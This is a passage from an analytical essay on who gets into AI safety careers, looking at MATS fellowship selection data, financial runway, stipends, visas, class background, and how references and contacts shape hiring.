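In the mixed group, a weak applicant with eight attempts has a 15% chance of getting in, far below the strong applicant's 42% on the first try. Runway helps both, but it doesn't make up for the difference in merit.

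After three failed attempts, an applicant from the mixed group has on average about a 3% chance at the next one, down from 6%, but a strong applicant still has a 42% chance. Rejection letters rarely help applicants work out which kind they are. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examines letters from about 20 organisations and finds that almost all of them advise people to reapply, and that many organisations send the same letter to near misses and to people with little prospect of success. Some people will therefore spend their savings on attempts that are unlikely to work, and others will give up too soon.

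The applications themselves take relatively little time. yeedrag spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application, 13 of them on the parts for particular streams. Eight applications of that length would take 176 hours, which someone with a full-time job could spread over a year at about three and a half hours a week. Financial runway probably matters more between attempts, when an applicant needs time to build skills and produce work that a selector can judge.

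### Applicants who came back

About a quarter of the applicants to MATS in summer 2026 had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* finds that mentors ranked returning applicants more than twice as often as they ranked first-time applicants.

| | Returning | First-time |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 567 | 1,633 |
| Ranked by a mentor | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| Reached stage 3 in the empirical track | 49% | 31% |
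| Ranked, among those who reached it | 25.9% | 14.6% |
| Average score, among those who reached it | 2.51 | 2.44 |

MATS concludes that most of the gap arose in the earlier stages, before mentors got involved. Its figures point to both. Returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely to reach stage 3, and those who did were about 1.8 times as likely to be on a mentor's list, although their scores were hardly higher. (The stage 3 sample has 791 people, while another MATS table gives 638 for the empirical track, so the split between stages is approximate.)

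If people never improved and every rejected applicant tried again, returning applicants should do slightly worse than newcomers, because the strongest would already have got in. In the mixed group above, their chance would be 4.5% instead of 6%. At MATS, however, returning applicants do better than newcomers. They may have become better researchers, or they may have learned how to fill in the form and which streams to choose. Those who had come close may also have been more likely to reapply, in which case they were already better than the average newcomer when they first applied.

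Money could cause any of these. Savings pay for a year of study between attempts, and they also affect who can afford to reapply. But MATS asked only whether people had applied before, so the data can't show how much of the advantage comes from runway. MATS suggests recording which round people applied to before and whether mentors ranked them that time. It could then compare each person's two applications, and a question about paid work in between would show who could afford time to improve.

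### What trying costs experienced people

Interviews from 2026 covered 18 mid-career professionals trying to move into AI safety and seven leaders and recruiters on the hiring side. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, government and health care. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and mentoring programmes.

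One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including a work trial and two work tests that took eight hours in all. If Marta had been living on her savings, she would have spent $16,000 of her $20,000 over those eight months. Another applicant found several essay questions on forms that were supposed to take half an hour. Five people said such estimates were often far too low.

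Unpaid and badly paid entry work favours people with savings or a partner's income. Three interviewees could afford it themselves but knew others who couldn't. Three had won transition grants or paid fellowships, and one person who got into the field still found the grants opaque and hard to navigate from outside. Seven eventually felt unable to keep investing in the move. Money was one reason, and another was not knowing whether further effort had any chance of succeeding, partly because selectors looked for insider signals that newcomers couldn't recognise.

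Hiring was difficult for employers too. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A long process may therefore prevent some hiring mistakes. The interviewers complain that employers consider the harm a bad hire can do but not the harm of leaving a post empty for months, and that nobody accounts for the hours applicants spend.

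These interviews can show that such problems exist, but "seven of 18" is not an estimate of the share of people in the field who run out of money or hope. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article by the same interviewers about hiring in AI safety, and people with bad experiences had more reason to respond. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had got into the field from those who were still trying.

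### Is it fair to select for tolerance of uncertainty?

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months in which Marais, a freelance web designer, treated paid work like a side project. Marais redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations as a volunteer, took courses and went to conferences, and by June had promising leads but no paid contract in the field. In a reply, Karen Maria Alston asked whether the system was selecting people who can afford long periods of uncertainty instead of those who could contribute most. One of Alston's mentors was leaving the field because they had family obligations and needed an income. Marais agreed that this selection was happening but wondered whether it was partly appropriate, since the field depends on a fairly small pool of donors.

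This is partly right. A research group can lose its only funder, and an employee who panics at the first sign of trouble will contribute less, so tolerance of uncertainty is part of merit if merit means expected contribution. But whether someone can go months without pay depends on their savings as well as their temperament.

Suppose 100 equally skilled people try to enter the field. Fifty of them tolerate uncertainty well and fifty don't, and half of each group has savings. After six months without pay, 20 of the 25 tolerant people with savings are still trying, along with 15 of the 25 cautious people with savings. Only five of the 25 tolerant people without savings are left, and none of the cautious ones. Of the 40 who remain, 63% are tolerant and 88% have savings, both up from 50%. These numbers are invented, but with similar numbers, unpaid work selects mostly for savings and loses most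 of the people who have the right temperament but no savings.

Marais doesn't claim that savings are useful in themselves, but they may well be, because an employee who has them can survive a gap between grants. A funder can remove much of that risk, though, by making longer grants or covering such gaps. Another commenter, Mark Aiken, suggests that organisations hire newcomers for short projects. If these are paid, an employer can see how someone copes with an insecure job without first excluding everyone who can't work for free.

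### What stipends and grants pay

Money is less of a problem once someone has a place on a well-funded fellowship. Anthropic offered fellows in the United States $3,850 a week for its May and July 2026 cohorts. Pivotal Research's *AI Safety Research Fellow* advertised a smaller stipend in London. People who need money to study or change careers can apply for BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* or Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*.

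| Source | What it pays | Wait | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, January 2027 | $19,200 for 12 weeks, plus housing and travel | 19 weeks from deadline to first day | Full time and in person for most fellows |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | About $65,000 for four months | At least 15 weeks from deadline to first day | Right to work in the US, UK or Canada |
| Pivotal Research, February 2026 | £6,000–£8,000 for nine weeks, plus help with travel and housing | 10 weeks from deadline to first day | Full time in London |
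| BlueDot | $20,000–$200,000 | About 2 weeks for a decision | Full time, with evidence of recent progress |
| Coefficient Giving | Depends on the plan | Aims for 6 weeks for a decision | The money must make a difference |

MATS paid fellows $40 an hour in summer 2023 and cut the rate to $30 the following winter after surveying former fellows. On average, they said they would have taken part for $13.50 an hour, and more than a third would have come for nothing. The lower rate paid for about 18 extra places. But MATS could survey only people who had attended, as it acknowledged at the time, so the average left out anyone who had stayed away because of money. The stipend was $15,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, and MATS has since raised it to $40 an hour for a program of the same length.

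The early steps into AI safety pay the least. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes the part-time programmes as unpaid and the competitive, full-time ones as paid. People have to show some ability to get into a paid programme, so they most need savings or spare evenings before they get into one.

Transition grants only partly fill this gap. BlueDot had awarded $5.3 million in 84 of them, an average of about $63,000, which would cover Marta's full costs for 21 months. But it wants applicants to show concrete recent action as well as an intention to enter the field, which someone with no free time would struggle to do. Recipients also can't keep even a part-time job. BlueDot also makes "rapid grants" of up to $20,000, which can cover living costs and take about 15 minutes to apply for. According to BlueDot's *Grants*, it had made 1,359 of these, worth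 $4.3 million. The average of about $3,200 would extend Marta's runway by six or seven weeks, perhaps long enough to finish one project.

Coefficient's terms favour people with fewer alternatives. It may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent support from elsewhere, though its stated test is about other funding, not family wealth. BlueDot, by contrast, will fund people who could have made the move anyway, if money would make it faster or more ambitious. Coefficient also pays for master's degrees and doctorates, which BlueDot generally doesn't.

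Some of Coefficient's past recipients describe what the money changed. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software company, estimates that moving into AI safety would have taken several months longer without a grant. Cecil Abungu, a lawyer who won two grants, would probably have had to take other work to pay for a PhD. Coefficient chose these cases because they turned out well, but they suggest that a grant sometimes helps someone enter the field sooner when they would have entered anyway.

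Neither funder gives an acceptance rate with these terms, so applicants can't estimate their odds as they can for MATS. The forms are short (Coefficient limits proposals to 250 words), so the interviewee who complained of opacity probably meant that it's hard to know what funders look for.

Delays can do as much damage as rejections. In a comment on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, an applicant reported hearing nothing for about four months, despite sending two emails. The fund was short of money and had put on hold about 40% of the grants it wanted to make. A four-month wait would have cost Marta $8,000.

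That fund, a well-known place where individuals could apply at any time without an introduction, is now closing. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) explains that its managers want to do other work and that grants to individuals often brought legal complications. Up to three quarters of the remaining money will go out mainly through Lightcone Commons, which plans a round about every three months, and the rest will go to a new Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises early-stage and fast grants from a full-time team, and an open call with rolling decisions. People without contacts should therefore still have somewhere to apply, but the new fund has no track record yet on response times.

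### Visas and relocation

Nationality can matter as much as money. Anthropic sponsors visas for regular staff but not for its fellows. It says over 35% of past fellows later joined the company full time, so people who can't get a work permit on their own also miss a good route to a permanent job.

MATS is more open. It provides US J-1 exchange visas, and about half of its fellows are international. It suggests London as a fallback for people who have trouble getting into the United States, but offers no visa support there, so this mostly helps those who already have the right to be in Britain. Exceptionally strong candidates with other major responsibilities can ask to attend half time, unless they are in the United States on a J-1 visa. A parent from abroad who can work only 20 hours a week would therefore need a right to stay in Britain or a mentor who accepts remote work.

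There are more than 20 countries where BlueDot can't send money, including India and China, which together have about a third of the world's people. Coefficient's programme accepts applicants from any country. Marta's $20,000 would last longer in many of the countries where BlueDot can't send money. If she spent $800 a month and had no income, it would last 25 months. But saving that much on a local salary would take far longer, and moving to Berkeley or London would raise her costs again.

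Relocation also creates problems that a stipend doesn't solve. MATS pays for travel and housing, but a fellow may still have rent to pay at home, or a partner who can't leave a job for three months. Marais, too, would like opportunities that don't require people to move for months at a time. Some employers hold in-person work tests over several days, and the interviewees pointed out that candidates far from the main centres then need time off and perhaps a visa before they have an offer. Selectors may not notice whom they lose this way, because people who know they can't travel have little reason to apply.

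### Class origin

Nobody seems to have published figures on the family backgrounds of AI safety researchers. The closest figures are for effective altruism, a movement many of them came from. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 17.2% of respondents were the first generation of their family to attend university, including 11.5% of US residents and 20.5% of UK residents. For comparison, 33% of US students in 2011–12 had parents who had not attended college, and at Harvard the figure is about 15%.

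This suggests that Americans in the movement came from unusually educated families, but the comparison is rough. Respondents who live in the United States may have studied elsewhere, and the share of first-generation students has fallen over time. That share also differs between countries, so the British figure doesn't show that the movement was more open in Britain. Many respondents had attended elite universities, which admit fewer first-generation students, so much of the selection may have happened before they heard of effective altruism. Nobody knows how well the 2,166 respondents represented the movement in 2020, let alone AI safety today.

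There is much better evidence on academics. *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty* (Morgan, LaBerge and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 7,204 professors in eight disciplines at American universities that grant doctorates. Of these professors, 22.2% had at least one parent with a PhD, as did 26.0% of those in computer science. Professors were between 12 and 25 times as likely as the general population to have such a parent. The range is wide because the census counts individual adults, while the survey asked about either parent. Professors had also grown up in neighbourhoods where the median income was about 24% higher than usual. Only about 15% of the professors contacted answered the question about their parents, but differences in who chose to reply are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

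Professors were also about twice as likely as other people with doctorates to have a parent with a doctorate. That could reflect money, encouragement, inside knowledge or the universities they had attended. In *The Class Gap in Career Progression*, Stansbury and Rodriguez (2026) removed some of these differences by comparing people with doctorates in the same field from the same university. They used surveys of American scientists and social scientists from 1993 to 2021, and accounted for gender, race and country of birth. They compared people who had no parent with a four-year degree to people who had a parent with a graduate degree, such as one in law or medicine, but not a PhD. They excluded PhDs from the second group to measure general advantage rather than the benefit of having an academic in the family.

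The two groups were equally likely to end up with tenure, a permanent academic post. But among those with tenure, people from less educated families were 4.2 percentage points, or 10%, less likely to have it at a leading research university. They also earned about 3% less. These gaps are small next to the 12- to 25-fold difference that Morgan and colleagues found, which suggests most of the selection by class happens before or during the doctorate. If AI safety is similar, a fellowship could judge its applicants fairly and still admit few people from poorer families.

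Stansbury and Rodriguez compared people from less and more educated families. Differences in merit, measured by the quality and quantity of published research, explained at most two fifths of the gap in the rank of their universities and less than one fifth of the gap in getting tenure. The study found no sign that people from less educated families preferred to live near relatives or to take better-paid jobs at less prestigious places. It also found a gap among people with doctorates who worked in industry, and that gap grew with experience.

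The gap persists among professors with secure salaries, so savings alone can't easily explain it. The academics from less educated families had fewer co-authors, and those co-authors had weaker publication records. They also received fewer National Science Foundation grants and fewer citations than their own publications would predict. Stansbury and Rodriguez could not test the cause directly, but they think these academics probably found it harder to build useful professional relationships and learn the unwritten rules of academic life.

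## Social networks and references: information or favour

Academics from less educated families seem to find it harder to build useful professional relationships, which can help a career in several ways. Suppose Ines wants a job at a research group where her former colleague Viktor works. Viktor might tell her about the opening before the group advertises it. He might give the group true information about her, for example that she once found a serious error everyone else had missed. Or he might do her a favour by pressing the group to hire her because he likes her.

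It matters which of these happens. An employer can give everyone the same news by advertising the job. True information helps the group choose well, although only people who have worked with someone like Viktor can benefit from it. A favour gives Ines a place that a better candidate might have had. Each would leave a different pattern in data on applicants:

| What the contact supplies | Who applies | Who gets in | How they do afterwards |
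|---|---|---|---|
| News | More people with contacts | People with contacts do no better than equally good strangers | No difference |
| Information | Little difference | Good candidates with contacts gain, weak ones lose | Selectors make fewer mistakes about people with contacts |
| Favour | Little difference | Everyone with contacts gains | Those who got in only through the favour do worse |

A contact often supplies more than one of these at once. In the earlier example of four applicants, Tomas's friend gave him news by telling him which stream needed someone like him. If the friend had also put in a word with the mentor, nobody could have told from the list of offers which had made the difference.

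### News travels through acquaintances

The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973) that acquaintances are often better sources of job news than close friends, because close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same things, while acquaintances know different people. He interviewed professionals, technicians and managers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 who had found the job through a contact, only 16.7% had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, while 55.6% had seen them less often but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less.

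One objection is that most people have far more acquaintances than close friends, so acquaintances would pass on most job news even if each were less useful than a friend. Granovetter thought this inconclusive because nobody had counted how many acquaintances and close friends people have.

The interviews also show that news of a job and influence are hard to separate. In 39.1% of cases, the news came directly from an employer the person already knew, and in 45.3% it came through one person in between. The few who heard through a longer chain were much less likely to have a contact who used influence for them, and the contact was about as useful to them as a newspaper advertisement.

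LinkedIn tested the idea in 2015 and 2019 by randomly varying the contacts it suggested to over 20 million members, so that some gained more close ties and others more distant ones. In the raw data, people seemed more likely to move to a company where a close contact worked, but the randomised comparison showed the opposite. New contacts with about ten mutual connections helped most, and those with many more helped less. When LinkedIn measured closeness by how often people exchanged messages, the most distant contacts helped most.

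Members who gained distant contacts also applied for more jobs, especially in industries that rely heavily on software. This suggests that much of the benefit came from information about jobs. But we can't tell from a move to a contact's company what the contact did, and the experiments didn't measure whether the people hired were good at their jobs.

### Telling information from favour

Information and favour are harder to tell apart than news, because both can get a doubtful candidate in. Bramoullé and Huremović (2017), in *Promotion through Connections*, developed a method that needs only candidates' records and the jury's decisions. In a simple version, with e ≈ 2.718:

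chance of promotion = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = (grade + favour) ÷ spread

The grade is how far above or below the cutoff a candidate looks on paper. Favour is a bonus for knowing someone on the jury. The spread is how random the jury's decisions look to an outsider who sees only the candidates' records. It is 1 for candidates without a contact, and larger for connected candidates if the jury knows things about them that their records leave out. The table uses grades of −2, 0 and 2, a favour of 1 and a spread of 2.

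| | Weak on paper | Borderline | Strong on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Contact supplies only favour | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Contact supplies only information | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Contact supplies both | 38% | 62% | 82% |

The weak candidate's chance rises from 12% to 27% whether the cause is a favour or information. The strong candidate gains from a favour but loses from information, because an 88% chance can fall much further than it can rise. To tell the two causes apart, researchers therefore need to look at people who would probably have succeeded anyway.

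The method also requires that which candidates know a jury member be close to random. Otherwise, candidates with contacts might be better in ways their records don't show. Spain came close to this from 2002 to 2006, when academics had to pass a national exam to become associate or full professors. After applications closed, officials chose the seven members of each jury by drawing balls from a drum, so whether a candidate faced a friend was a matter of luck.

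Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, used these draws to measure how much a connection on the jury helped a candidate. Having a doctoral adviser or co-author on the jury raised a candidate's chance of promotion by 78%, which would turn a typical 11% chance into about 20%. A colleague from the same university raised it by 35%, and a more distant contact, such as someone who had examined the candidate's thesis, by 19%. Only 22 of the 832 professors drawn to judge their own former doctoral students resigned from the jury.

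Over the next five years, people promoted with a distant contact on the jury published more than others who were promoted. Those promoted with an adviser, co-author or colleague on the jury had weaker records before and after promotion. That looks like favour, though close contacts may also have known about strengths that don't lead to publications, such as a willingness to help colleagues. In the journal version, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) conclude that bias outweighs information for close contacts and that distant ones "may" improve selection.

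Comparing later output takes years and can't measure favour and information separately when both are present. Promotion itself may also help some people's research more than others', which would bias the comparison. Bramoullé and Huremović used a method that avoids these problems to study the same Spanish exams, academic promotions in Italy and political promotions in China. They found favour in every group, but signs of useful information only among candidates for associate professor, whose abilities juries knew less about.

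Excluding everyone who knows a candidate can also make decisions worse. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Their expertise improved decisions at least as much as their bias harmed them.

Fellowship applicants usually have shorter records than Spanish professors, so an honest contact should be able to add more to what selectors know about them. But people in a small field have many chances to do each other favours, and we can't estimate from Spanish academia how often they do.

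### Referrals when nobody has a favour to give

Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, tested whether referrals contain information by acting as the employer. In 2013, they hired workers in the Philippines through oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work, and asked them to recommend others. They then hired everyone, referred or not, who applied at $3 an hour or less, so a friend's recommendation could not affect who was hired.

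In one experiment, workers tested an airline website every other day for 12 days. Referred workers performed better and were less likely to quit, even when they knew that the person who had recommended them would never see their results. Four months later, a different firm, where none of the referrers worked, offered jobs to the same people. The referred workers still did better, and an employer could have predicted little or none of the difference from their résumés.

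Some referrers received daily updates on their friends' work and were led to think that their own promotion depended on it, but their friends didn't work noticeably harder. In another experiment, pairs had to agree on a slogan when each partner knew only one of the two rules for it. Referred workers did substantially better with the person who had recommended them than with someone else's referrer. A reference may therefore predict performance partly because the two people already work well together, an advantage that would help a research group only if it employs both.

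Pallais and Sands also explain why comparing only the people an employer hires can mislead. Suppose an employer hires everyone expected to score at least 60. Ten applicants with good references would score 70 on average, and the employer hires them all. Twenty strangers would score 50 on average, and the employer hires only the two with outstanding résumés, who score 75. The hired strangers outperform the referred workers, even though the references were accurate and useful.

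These were short, low-paid jobs, and the referrers had no history with the firm and little to gain by recommending a friend who was a weak candidate. The experiments show that people can know useful things about each other, but not that they will report those things honestly when a friend wants a scarce fellowship place.

### References at MATS

Applicants to MATS in summer 2026 could name up to two referees, and mentors saw the references in stage 3. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* used a language model to sort referees by where they worked, and compared how often mentors ranked the applicants.

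| Referee works at | Applicants with such a referee | Ranked, with one | Ranked, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| University, in AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| AI or machine-learning company | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

Mentors ranked applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation 2.7 times as often as everyone else. Part of this gap arises because the comparison group includes 412 people with no referee on record, of whom mentors ranked only three. Many of the 412 hadn't reached the stage that asked for a referee. Excluding all 412 raises the comparison group's rate from 7.2% to 8.9%, which still leaves a large gap.

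Merit could also explain much of it. People usually get a referee at an AI safety organisation by doing AI safety work, and MATS's score rewarded relevant experience directly. Among the 791 people who reached stage 3 in the empirical track, having such a referee predicted ranking only weakly (AUC 0.568). Of the 189 successful applicants whom mentors ranked, 140 had no referee from an AI safety organisation, though all but three of these had a referee of some other kind.

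The ranking rates alone can't show whether the reference's own contribution was information or favour. Suppose all applicants looked alike on paper and had a 7.2% chance without a contact. In the model of promotions above, a favour of about 1.14 would raise that to 19.6%, and so would a spread of about 1.81 with no favour. When few people get in, good news gets some applicants in who would otherwise have failed, while bad news mostly affects people who would have failed anyway. Honest references can therefore help connected applicants as a group just as much as favours do.

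Later performance gives a second clue, but only for the previous cohort, because mentors hadn't yet rated the 2026 fellows. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the other 54. If roughly 30% of fellows score 8 or higher, as in MATS's other cohorts, the 95% interval for this gap is about −0.1 to 0.8. The 40 fellows with a referee from academic AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the rest. MATS compared seven kinds of referee, so one or two gaps of this size could be due to chance.

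MATS also tested whether knowing if a fellow had an AI safety referee improved predictions based on its central reviewers' scores. Among 59 fellows, the share of variance explained was 18.3% with or without that information.

If references contain information, we would expect this result from reviewers who had read them properly. They would already have included what they learned from the references in their scores, particularly the score for motivation to work on AI safety, so the references would add nothing further. The slightly higher ratings are also consistent with this explanation.

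But the result also fits favour. Reviewers may have given higher scores to people with familiar referees, and mentors from the same small circle may then have rated those fellows generously. The inflated scores would predict the inflated ratings, and the reference would again add nothing to the prediction. If only the reviewers had been generous, fellows with AI safety referees should have had lower ratings than others with the same scores. MATS found no sign of that, but with only 59 fellows, it could have missed a true difference of half a point in either direction, by a rough calculation.

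The test used for professors wouldn't settle the matter at MATS, because it depends on people who would probably succeed without a contact, and mentors left most of even the highest scorers unranked. An experiment would work better:

- MATS could hide the referee's name and employer from mentors for a random half of applicants, while leaving the text of the reference in place.
- People who didn't know the referees could later judge the fellows' work without seeing the applications.

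If mentors who saw referees' names picked more people with AI safety referees, and those people did better work than the fellows picked without names, the names were useful information. If their work was no better or was worse, the mentors were mainly showing favour. A name can be informative because mentors know how strict a referee is, so not every effect of a name in the experiment should count as bias.

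A programme can also vary the referee's motives. In a job-referral experiment, Witte randomised whether people earned a bonus based on the performance of the person they recommended, and whether that person knew who had recommended them. Someone who recommends a friend anonymously can't expect a favour in return, so any difference between whom people recommend anonymously and whom they recommend by name would show how much such favours matter.

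Until someone does this, it's risky to give references more weight. MATS suggests making it more obvious to mentors whether an applicant has a referee from an AI safety organisation, because this is the easiest way to tell whether a person is in the field. But people already in the field aren't necessarily good at the work, and a fellowship exists partly to bring in people who aren't in it yet. The follow-up analysis warns against relying on the indicator to predict performance.

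### Hiring people a colleague has worked with

References seem to matter even more for jobs than for fellowships. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. In hiring, employers relied most on having worked directly with the candidate, or on a trusted colleague who had done so and could vouch for them. They learned more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

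The employer has to know how to interpret the referee's praise. Interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic recommendations, because every professor calls their students brilliant. The word is much more informative coming from a known safety researcher who uses it for only one student in ten.

Employers defend hiring through trusted references by pointing to a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, and a bad hire uses up one of those places. Suppose a good hire is worth 10 to a research group and a bad one is worth −12, mostly because of the supervisor's time. Suppose also that a candidate with a trusted reference has an 80% chance of working out, and a stranger with a good résumé has a 50% chance. Hiring the candidate with the reference is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 on average, while hiring the stranger is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5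 × 12 = −1. Even a group with no wish to favour its friends would do better to leave the job empty than to hire the stranger.

The objection is that a stranger can't get a trusted reference without first working with someone in the field. Suppose 1,000 equally able people want 50 jobs a year, and 100 of the people have already worked with an insider. Employers fill 45 jobs through references and five through open competition. If only strangers enter the competition, people with references have a 45% chance of a job and the other 900 have a 0.6% chance. The following year, only five of those 900 have gained the experience they need to get a reference. The number of outsiders who can gain that experience depends almost entirely on the number of openly advertised jobs, however good the outsiders are.

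Caution about hiring strangers can be reasonable for each employer and still harm the field. A group that takes a chance on a stranger bears the full loss if it goes badly. If it goes well, the stranger gains a reference that any other group can use to hire them away. Employers therefore have little reason to pay for such trials themselves, so a funder who cares about the whole field may have to.

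Some interviewees wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people, though the candidates would produce less research. In the example, if a trial reliably showed who would work out but took 2 off the expected value, the stranger's expected value would rise from −1 to 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. That makes the stranger worth trying, although the candidate with a reference is still the safer choice. Other interviewees thought even three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A four-week trial would presumably be worse at that, and it would also take up supervisors' time.

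Interviewees also suggested that fellowship mentors write a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help fellows whose mentors are less well connected, especially if employers could check how accurate a mentor's earlier predictions were, but it wouldn't help people who never got a fellowship.

MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, mostly about technical jobs. It chose the organisations itself, and it has an interest in concluding that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs, since it runs one and asks for donations in the same report. The interviews also cover only people who make hiring decisions, so they are good evidence that employers trust references but weak evidence that this trust is justified.

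### Fourteen trainees who failed the screen

One MATS mentor ran a separate training programme, and 23 of its trainees also applied in the main round for summer 2026. They made up 1% of applicants but 7% of those whom mentors ranked.

| Group | People | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees who passed the central screen | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Trainees who failed it | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| Other empirical-track applicants who failed it, with no special route | 892 | 0 |

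The contrast between 57% and zero is less dramatic than it looks because the 892 never had a comparable chance. Only 11 of them were invited to a work test, so most were eliminated before a mentor could consider them. Some might have done as well as the trainees if a mentor had watched them work.

The stronger evidence is that trainees who failed the screen did as well as those who passed. The groups are so small that a large difference could have gone undetected, but a mentor who has seen someone do research probably knows things that a language model can't learn from a form. Another special route also found people the screen would have missed. MATS let in 14 applicants because of high scores on a coding test, and mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had passed the screen normally. Failing the screen is therefore not strong evidence that someone lacks merit,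 in either sense.

The eight trainees must still have reached a ranking by some route other than the central score, and MATS thinks this could have been the mentor's own process. If the person who trained them also ranked them, the ranking repeats that person's opinion and doesn't confirm it. MATS left the comparison with the mentor's own ranking for later.

MATS's account of the scores is also confusing. MATS says the 14 trainees scored clearly below the cutoff, but gives the cutoff as 0.00 and their average score as 2.12. The other rejected applicants averaged 1.78 and everyone in stage 3 averaged 2.46, so the trainees may have been closer to passing than MATS suggests.

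Better information and a side door can both be part of the explanation. The mentor may have judged all eight correctly, and equally good people who had never met the mentor would still have been shut out. How people got into the separate programme therefore matters a lot. If anyone could apply and the mentor chose by testing their work, the programme was a second, more careful entrance exam. If people needed an introduction, it moved the advantage of contacts one step earlier. To find out whether the mentor's information was good, MATS could ask mentors with no link to the programme to judge these fellows' finished projects alongside those of fellows who had passed the screen. (This is a small case of the more general test that compares success at the gate with later performance.)

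### Fellowships as a source of contacts

A fellowship can give contacts to people who had none. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* summarises a survey of 123 former fellows, in which the benefits they mentioned most were connections and a stronger résumé, ahead of skills they had learned directly. The survey covers only people who chose to answer, and those who stayed in touch with the programme may have gained more contacts than the rest.

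An earlier survey had more mixed results. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes about their careers, and 72 responded, 46% of those eligible. Of these, 63% had met a research collaborator through the fellowship and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the listed types of connection. But when MATS asked how the fellowship had helped them in hiring, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills and 38% a record that employers could easily recognise. The two surveys covered different people and may have asked different questions, so they can't show whether contacts became more important over time.

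Contacts and skills are also hard to separate in people's memories. One alumnus had been in almost continuous discussion with a mentor for nearly two years, which would improve anyone's research as well as their references. One person might describe that as a connection and another as training.

If contacts are a large part of a fellowship's benefit, rejected applicants lose more than months of study. They can learn to program or reproduce a paper alone, but they can't write their own references. Chance in selection can then leave one of two equally good people with fewer contacts for years. For the same reason, a fellowship that admits people without contacts does more for fair access than one that admits people who already have them, even if both groups learn equally fast.

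### One applicant's account of a closed loop

*The Cost of a Closed Loop* is a pseudonymous essay by a product designer who spent a year trying to enter a niche between AI safety and animal welfare. One organisation rejected the designer three times in nine months, while its material for investors described a product the designer had built. The organisation's leader then asked the designer to volunteer as a graphic designer on a project it supported. Another programme reversed a rejection without explanation after the designer asked for feedback. The designer had more success outside this community, including an award that pays for the next project, and concluded that people inside it mostly choose those they already know.

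This is one side's account, and the pseudonym that protects the organisations also prevents anyone from checking the story or hearing their reasons. They may have had few places and many stronger applicants, and an organisation can admire a product without needing its designer on a research team. Still, if the account is accurate, the organisation had seen good evidence of the designer's work and preferred other candidates. If it chose them because of who knew whom, better information about applicants wouldn't fix the problem.

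The essay also discusses how referrals would affect a movement that is 70% male if three in four people recommend someone of their own gender. The effect depends on whether men and women do this at the same rate. If they do, 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60% of the people recommended will be men, a smaller share than in the movement. But three in four could also be an average of men who recommend men 90% of the time and women who recommend women 40% of the time. Then 81% of those recommended will be men, and referrals will make the imbalance worse. To know which is happening, an organisation would have to record who recommended whom.

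Even good records of referrals would leave out people who never applied because the field looked closed to outsiders. In an article from the American Economic Association, Li gives the example of a science student from a minority group or a rural college who decides not to enter a field that looks "very clubby". A programme could treat every applicant fairly and still lose that student.

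## Prestige, group identity and shared views

References come from people who know the applicant, but evaluators also react to details in a stranger's application, such as a famous university, an unfamiliar name or the right vocabulary. These details can be evidence of merit, but they can also sway a decision when they reveal nothing about the applicant's work.

### Famous universities

The most detailed figures on where people studied are for effective altruism, not AI safety. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 1,652 people named a university they had attended. Almost 30% had been to one of the world's top 25, and almost 80% to one in the top 200.

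This is only a rough guide to AI safety. Many people in effective altruism work on global poverty or animal welfare, only 18.5% of respondents gave research as their main career strategy, and many AI safety researchers have nothing to do with the movement. Highly involved people were probably also more likely to answer. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey of a more relevant group, about 125 alignment researchers, with questions on demographics and personality among other subjects. But even if the respondents were typical, a sample of that size could only estimate a share of 30% to within about eight percentage points.

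Several things could explain a large share of elite graduates in AI safety. Effective altruism groups have recruited heavily at elite universities, which admit many able people and may teach them well. To find out whether evaluators respond to a university's name itself, researchers have to hide or change it.

### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) varied the author name that reviewers saw on a finance paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, wrote the paper, and a journal editor invited about 3,300 people to review it. In the cleanest comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

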